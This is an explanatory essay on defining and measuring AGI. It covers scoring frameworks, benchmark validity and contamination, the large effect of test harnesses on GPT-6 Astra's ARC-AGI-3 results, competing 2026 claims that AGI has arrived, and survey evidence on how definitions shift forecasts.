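| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
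| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The framework divides the points for each ability among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for working out rules from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. The framework describes the tasks but has no fixed exam, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

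GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 tested couldn't process images or sound. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, because neither could keep learning from experience after training ended.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% is therefore out of date as a measure of the best AI, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor any other 2026 model has an official score. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4, running with software that lets it act as an agent, would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubts that it would get full marks on every ability. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the framework,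 gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he didn't publish their scores.

### Four ways to combine the same results

Suppose an AI system takes tests of ten abilities, each marked out of 100. It scores 100 on seven of them and 60, 40 and 0 on the others. Whether it counts as AGI depends on how we combine the ten results.

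| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (add the scores and divide by ten) | 80 | AGI if the pass mark is 80 or lower |
| Share of abilities with a score of 90 or more | 70% | AGI if a system has to do well at most things |
| Minimum (the lowest score) | 0 | Not AGI at any pass mark above 0 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the tenth root) | 0 | Not AGI at any pass mark above 0 |

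The ordinary mean lets high scores make up for low ones, whereas the minimum reflects only the lowest score. Suppose the system's zero is for remembering anything from one day to the next. A firm that wants a contract checked in a single sitting could ignore the zero, so the mean would be a fairer measure for it. A firm that wants a building project run for six months would find the same system useless, so the minimum would be a better guide. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding what the system is for and which failures are tolerable.

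Both of the stricter rules have odd consequences. Under the minimum, our system ties with one that scores 0 on everything. The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If the system's worst score rose from 0 to 1, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 55, while its ordinary mean would rise only from 80 to 80.1.

A single formula, the power mean, includes three of the four rules:

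$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^{\,p} + x_2^{\,p} + \cdots + x_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the *x*'s are the ten scores, and *p* is an exponent that controls how much the low scores count. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* becomes more negative. Our system scores 80 when *p* is 1, about 71 when *p* is 0.5, and 0 when *p* reaches 0. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models across a range of exponents. This shows how the exponent affects the scores, but someone still has to choose the range.

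Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary mean for their score, but they require 100% for AGI. Each of the ten abilities is worth at most ten points, so a system needs full marks on all of them to reach 100%. Their test for AGI is therefore as strict as judging a system by its lowest score, and averaging affects only scores below 100%. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by a form of "amnesia" if it scored zero on long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the ten separate results as well as the total.

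DeepMind's levels depend on how a system performs on most tasks, so they resemble the rule that counts how many abilities pass. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter and requires a system's worst result in every family of abilities to reach a set threshold.

GPT-5's overall result varies widely with the scoring rule. Its mean across the ten abilities is 57%, it reached 90% of the available marks on three of them, and its minimum and geometric mean are both 0.

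### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Critics can fairly question why the Hendrycks framework gives its ten abilities equal weight. Within those abilities, planning is worth one point and a natural, responsive voice is worth three, yet most employers would rather have an assistant that plans well than one that sounds natural. How the list divides abilities also affects the weights. *A minimal dynamical model* lists long-term storage and retrieval as one of its 16 abilities, but the Hendrycks framework counts them as two. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

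Other researchers have chosen very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also draws on CHC theory, gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a system with no body or senses could get at most half marks. Hendrycks and colleagues give no marks for movement or touch.

They reply that they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that other choices could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones credits them for taking the list of abilities from an established theory, which they can't rewrite to get the verdict they want. But he points out that the theory doesn't specify how to adapt the tests, what to weight more heavily or how to combine the results, and he wants anyone who makes those choices to disclose them.

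GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it would score at least as high whatever the weights. The claim that GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI depends much more on the weights. Even if everyone accepted them, a score of 57% wouldn't mean that developers had done 57% of the work, because the remaining points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones.

### Do tests for people work on machines?

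A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. An intelligence test can have good construct validity for people but poor validity for machines, because the two may get the right answer in different ways. When a psychologist reads out a list of numbers and asks someone to repeat it backwards, the person has to hold the numbers in mind. A language model given the same list as text can refer back to it throughout the task, so a perfect answer is weaker evidence of memory in the model than in the person.

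Morris and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 and said that researchers should check whether human tests are suitable for computers before using them that way. Fletcher and Khan add that psychologists disagree about what such tests measure even in people. They also say that AI benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified problems, while people often show their intelligence when information is missing and goals conflict.

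Khoja and Hiscott describe evidence that a test can measure the wrong ability. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an IQ test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. AI models given the original images did worse than most humans. With written descriptions of the same problems, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most humans. In another case, an engineer enlarged some of the grid puzzles in Chollet's ARC benchmark without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' main weakness was probably in seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them.

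These examples also support part of the reply to the criticism, that careful testing can reveal what is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities because workarounds can hide a system's weaknesses on broad tasks. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a very long record of past conversations each time it answers. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and, they argue, fails when a task lasts days or weeks.

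It is hard to say when a workaround should count as cheating. People use notebooks, and an employer may not care whether an assistant remembers a date or looks it up. But a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system searches the internet for answers. The software around a model during a test, known as the harness, can also greatly change its score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

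### Can a developer train for the test?

An AI system may score well on a test because its training data contained the questions or very similar ones, which researchers call contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI companies sometimes "juice" their results this way. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write new ones of the same kind, and not to assume that a system can do a task just because it has solved the published examples.

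Private questions offer stronger protection, especially if someone independent runs the test. But a developer can still train a system on thousands of similar problems without seeing the real ones. As with Chollet's example of OpenAI Five, the score would then be poor evidence of how the system would handle anything it hadn't practised.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Shane Legg proposed a way to do the testing that the 2023 levels lacked. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), says that earlier attempts, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people.

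Their list also has ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' list, it has separate entries for attention and social cognition but none for mathematics or speed. Both groups started from research on the human mind, which evidently doesn't lead to a single list.

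Under this method, testers give an AI system many tasks for each ability, using private questions and independent checks. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system beats on each ability. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

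This comparison group is easier to beat than the skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*. For instance, a system could know far more about medicine than the typical high-school graduate and still know less than the typical doctor.

A system above the human median on all ten abilities would still be unusual by human standards, so this is a more demanding standard than matching the average person. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one.

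Burnell and colleagues published profiles of imaginary systems and didn't grade any real ones. They found large gaps in the existing tests, so DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The contest covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, as Burnell and Kelly (2026) explain in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. DeepMind has since awarded prizes, and one winner, zxsimon, describes creating a test of executive functions in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*.

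### Does a score predict what a system will do in the world?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could score 100% on their framework without putting any plumbers out of work, and one that scored well below 100% could still transform an industry that depended on the few things it did best.

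A system's rating can also depend on how people use it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, because ordinary users struggled to write instructions that produced its best pictures. Burnell and colleagues note that a system's speed and its tendency to take risks affect how useful and safe it is, but neither is among their ten abilities.

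Todd suspects that even a system with full marks on the Hendrycks framework might not be AGI, because it could lack abilities that are hard to test. The scores may still help predict how well a system would do a job, since a system that can't plan will probably struggle with a long project. To find out, researchers would have to test many systems on the ten abilities, put those systems to work, and check whether the scores predicted which ones did the job well. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that such work is still needed, and recommend that anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job test it on that job.

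## Has AGI already been built?

People in the AI industry and in universities have been claiming since 2023 that AGI has arrived, and others have rejected every claim. The two sides often agree about what a system can do but disagree about what AGI requires, so how informative each claim is depends on the criterion used.

### Claims about the early language models

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 published a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They used a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists endorsed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. GPT-4 did well on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and the researchers concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. They also reported that it was poor at planning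 ahead and didn't learn from experience, although their definition includes both abilities.

Later that year Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that AGI was already here, without the qualifier "incomplete". Jina AI summarises their criterion as human competence at a wide range of tasks that a model wasn't explicitly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, language and reasoning are separate enough that someone who loses the power of speech through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess. He argues that language models have no such separation, and that they can now call on other programs where they are weak.

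This claim is about breadth, so pointing out a model's mistakes doesn't refute it. A better objection would be that the models' enormous training data included examples of most of those tasks, though that is hard for outsiders to check.

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models had reached human-level general intelligence. They said general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. No person is perfect or knows everything, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. This is a good answer to critics who point to chatbots' mistakes, but it works less well against those who say the models can't keep learning, because almost every healthy adult can learn a new job over a few months.

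### Jensen Huang's two declarations

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has twice said that AGI has arrived. The first time was in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Asked how long that would take, Huang said, "I think it's now." TechSpot reports that he added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," so a company that reached that value briefly and then collapsed would count.

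This is an odd test of general intelligence, because nearly all humans would fail it and a fairly narrow program might pass by writing one very popular app.

Huang declared for the second time that AGI had been achieved on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He posted "AGI has arrived" and gave no definition. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. The Free Press Journal adds that he cited four years of progress in OpenAI's models and said that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come into use.

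Nvidia profits when people believe its chips produce AGI, and TechSpot thought he sounded as if he was trying to sell more of them. That doesn't make him wrong, but his two statements conflict, which is a bigger problem. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with a model released in September, unless he had changed what he meant by the term.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). His call doesn't necessarily contradict Huang's claim, since anyone who believed AGI had arrived would have good reason to be cautious.

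### What Greg Brockman claimed for Astra

OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era at a press briefing and said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he said "I think we're there" but left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified for them. Android Authority points out that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI.

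Brockman was vaguer about the date in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't turned out that way.

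The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system behaves like something that can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its internal settings or by writing notes to itself on a "scratchpad", and he said notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. This is the nearest he came to a criterion for AGI, and many of the people who deny that AGI exists disagree with him on this point.

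### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a system

The most impressive evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark that François Chollet began in 2019. The first two versions used puzzles on coloured grids. The third uses simple games that the player has never seen and that come with no instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

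The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes, so a system that wins by trying thousands of moves at random gets little credit. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

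ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in its best run on the games held back for testing. In another run with the same harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and acknowledged that the result contradicted this.

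### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's own Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the record of the game gets too long, it replaces the record with a summary, a process called compaction.

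If you were learning an unfamiliar board game and your memory failed after every move, you would know why you made the last move and what you were planning only from what you had written on a notepad. You would probably play much worse than usual, although you would be no less intelligent.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so the model gradually lost access to its early moves. When OpenAI enabled two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score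 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The effect on Astra was larger. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
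| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's memory features and reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than with ARC Prize's harness and maximum reasoning. Keeping track of the game evidently mattered more than thinking harder about each move. The better results were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

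Astra's 99.9% is arguably the fairer score to compare with people's, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago when they play these games. The 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all used the same harness. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. Going from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a large improvement.

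According to the same article, a harness built by Nvidia produced a similar jump, taking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If so, a near-perfect result on these games isn't unique to Astra, and anyone who takes that result as proof of AGI would have to count Claude Opus 5 with Nvidia's harness as AGI too.

The score reflects efficiency as well as wins, so neither figure is the percentage of games that Astra won. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the environments, but OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low human figure, but the estimate suggests that Astra, with either harness, may have beaten a typical tester.

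ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and said it had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. It defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, with no more experience than they need. The games test this only in small worlds with fixed rules, where the same action always has the same effect and there is a definite way to win, which isn't true of most jobs. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where a model has to decide for itself what to remember.

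Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the benchmark measures the ability to reason about new problems and adapt efficiently, but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

### Astra and the other published tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research association, examined Huang's and Brockman's claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It first found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, but warned that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

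Some of the older proposals require a body. Columbia Engineering describes one from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who asked when a computer could go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test is whether a program could work as an accountant, a construction worker or a marriage counsellor. The society's list also includes Turing's imitation game, driving, robotics and independent scientific discovery. The society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers had proposed.

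The scores OpenAI published for Astra vary widely. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. It got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Averaging these scores wouldn't make sense because the tests differ in difficulty, but they look like the jagged profile of earlier models at a higher level.

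Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for flowing fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, but the announcement was easy to mistake for further evidence of the claims about Astra. The society warns against crediting one system with what several systems did.

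Astra's reliability was also in doubt. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that its rate of made-up answers on a test of knowledge was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, a large improvement but still a serious fault. Astra did worse than its predecessor on some other tests, including customer support for banks and reasoning over long documents. The Next Web, which reports these results, also says that OpenAI changed its launch post after publishing it. For instance, the rate of made-up answers on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. An evaluation specialist told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Two Stanford researchers were more suspicious and said that OpenAI had disclosed barely any details of the internal test.

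### Why others say it hasn't arrived

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that he could do everything it does himself, only more slowly. He also finds that it lacks a creative spark. His first complaint is a strange reason to deny that a system has human-level intelligence, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does, and faster, would meet most definitions. The lack of a creative spark is a better reason, although he gives no way to measure creativity.

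Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. He says it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn much better. This is close to Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning. Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people did, but only after a training run that used more than 100,000 processors. By contrast, ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, though it paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Still, Bach wants a machine that learns *better* than people, so a system could match human intelligence and fail his test.

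Many others who deny that AGI has been built point to models' lack of continual learning. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* explains that a language model's knowledge is frozen once training ends. A new employee improves every month, but a model starts its thousandth day with the same knowledge it had on its first, plus whatever notes its harness supplies. Brockman would say that the notes are enough if the system behaves as though it has learned. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view over the length of a game, but the benchmark doesn't test whether notes would still be enough after a year in an accounts department, where much of what people learn is hard to write down.

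Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, adds reliability to the list. In October 2026 he still placed AGI a few years away. In an April interview cited in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said AI still needed continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. He said models could solve difficult mathematical problems but still make basic mistakes in logic. The interview predates Astra, so some of his examples may be out of date.

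The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus has the most specific criterion. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, and they regard success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. When Huang made his September claim, Marcus replied that it came with "no evidence and no definitions" and called it an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes these remarks and also criticises Marcus.

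### "Jagged AGI" and a claim of superintelligence

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. To judge whether AGI had been built, he then tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against this definition with a series of hard assignments.

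Mollick told the AI to launch a business that would make $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and waterworks local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his business students had done this in a semester. But he stopped it before it took any money, partly because he wasn't sure it could run the company.

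Mollick also asked the model for original research. It found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, with no matching rise in several later signs of business activity. Mollick thought the design was clever and the paper was close to a real contribution, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. The model also hadn't registered its methods in advance, although he had asked it to. Its first attempt at another project, an online version of a notoriously hard literature course, was accurate but joyless. It fixed such problems within minutes when he pointed them out, but didn't identify them by itself.

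His verdict was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". One professor's experiments with a handful of projects can't show how a model compares with most experts at most tasks, and he judged much of the work himself. But they do suggest that the models' weaknesses have changed. He found few simple errors, and most of the problems were in taste and in judging when to stop.

Elon Musk made a much bigger claim the same month, writing on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that Musk's post didn't name a model or present any evidence of its own. Even if the proof is correct, it shows extraordinary ability in one field, working with a human expert,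 while superintelligence usually means exceeding people in nearly all fields.

Yann LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports that he said no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't do what an eight-year-old can do without training. One reader fairly objected to the 20-hour figure, since a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. Others said that driverless taxis already carry passengers, but these taxis can't yet drive everywhere and in all conditions.

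### The verdicts compared

Most of these people haven't said what would change their minds, so the last column gives evidence that should do so if they apply their own criteria.

| Claimant | Criterion | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft researchers, 2023 | Reasoning, planning, learning and other abilities from a 1994 definition | GPT-4 is an early, incomplete AGI | Reliable planning and learning from experience would make it complete |
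| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Competence at many tasks outside explicit training | AGI is here | Proof that the models had practised most of those tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Human-level ability across many fields, without perfection | AGI is here | Common failures at a wide range of things ordinary people can do |
| Huang, March 2026 | An AI could build a $1 billion business, even briefly | AGI is here | Repeated failures by AI-run businesses |
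| Huang, September 2026 | None given | AGI is here | Impossible to say |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Loosely, a system that learns from its users and adapts to them | "I think we're there" | Astra failing to adapt over a long period of work |
| ARC Prize, September 2026 | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | Doesn't claim that Astra is AGI | The same efficiency in open-ended, realistic settings |
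| Goertzel, September 2026 | Creativity, among other abilities | Not yet | Original ideas that he couldn't have had himself |
| Bach, September 2026 | Learning more from less data and computing power | Not yet | A small model that learns better than people |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Continual learning, memory and consistency | Not yet | A model that improves on the job and rarely makes basic mistakes |
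| Marcus, September 2026 | Eight of ten agreed tasks | Not shown | Success at eight |
| Mollick, November 2026 | As good as most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks | "Almost" | A model that notices and corrects its own lapses of judgment |

### Who is moving the goalposts?

Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance, but that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. Forrester accuses today's sceptics of still redrawing it. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but after Huang's claim he pointed to the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester thinks several of those tasks belong to superintelligence.

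Forrester is right that the tasks are too hard for a test of human-level intelligence, since very few well-educated adults could win a Pulitzer Prize. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks in 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus didn't make the test harder in response to its success. The other definition wouldn't have made it easy for Huang to win either, because it requires full marks on every ability, including long-term memory storage.

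It also matters whether critics have changed a test or the definition behind it. If a machine passes a test in a way the designers hadn't foreseen, they can reasonably write a better one. ARC Prize has done this twice while keeping the same general aim. Its next benchmark could be more questionable, because the organization is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and an AI's ability to improve itself. Most people have never invented anything important, so making either of these a condition of AGI would require more than many humans can do.

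LeCun's demand for better robots and cars matches an older version of the goal. Physical tasks were part of it in Minsky's day, and definitions dropped them only later.

That history supports the opposite charge, that AI companies are lowering the bar. Nobody has shown that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI, and Brockman didn't claim it. Saying that a model will cross "most people's AGI threshold" replaces the Charter's standard with a guess about public opinion. Huang's standard, a billion-dollar company that needn't last, is even looser. Agüera y Arcas also sets a low bar, but he hasn't changed it since 2023, so the charge doesn't apply to him.

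Anyone can avoid both accusations by writing down the tasks and the pass mark before the next model comes out. Of the people in the table, only Marcus has done this, together with Brundage, and they would still need judges to decide whether a book deserved a Pulitzer.

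## How much does the definition change a forecast?

Forecasters who want to check a prediction later have to write down in advance what will count as success, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet. They call these conditions resolution criteria. If different criteria moved the expected date of AGI by only a few months, people making plans could ignore the arguments about what the term means, but if the criteria moved it by decades, a forecast without a definition would be almost useless. To measure the effect, we need similar people to answer both versions of a question, because otherwise a later date might come from more sceptical forecasters.

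### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has come closest to running this experiment. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI Impacts asked random subsets of these researchers two similar questions.

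One question, with 1,714 usable answers, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could replace every dentist would count even if patients refused to use it.

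Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a difference of 69 years.

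This is strange because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task in accountancy better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which part of an accountant's job would take another seven decades to automate. The same gap has appeared in all four surveys in the series.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
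| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The report adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences the survey draws on. The forecast dates may therefore be later than researchers would give today, but the gap between them is still informative.

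The definition changes the forecast much less for early arrival. In the 2023 forecasts, the chance of HLMI reached 10% by 2027, and the chance of full automation reached 10% by 2037. A government preparing for early arrival would therefore be off by ten years if it used the wrong definition, compared with 69 years if it planned around the 50% date.

The gap also appears in the raw survey answers, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, when asked about the next 20 years, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of HLMI and a 2% chance of full automation.

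### Why the two dates might differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations, including differences in what came before each question. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the full automation question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases first may have led them to choose a later date.

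When respondents named the last jobs to be automated, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91), followed by the sciences (77). No category of manual trades made the top five. AI researchers evidently think that jobs like their own will be among the hardest to automate. These answers are evidence against another possible explanation, that respondents associated "task" with desk work and "occupation" with physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, where robots have progressed slowly.

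Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider only feasibility, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wonders whether they expected humans to bar AI from at least one job. Under the question's wording, such a ban would not justify a later date, but the mistake is easy to make. Even a review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told to consider only whether it was feasible.

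So we can't attribute all 69 years to the definition. To measure its effect alone, AI Impacts would have to give both groups the same preliminaries and change only the words "task" and "occupation".

Readers seldom see that there were two answers. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and one gave both.

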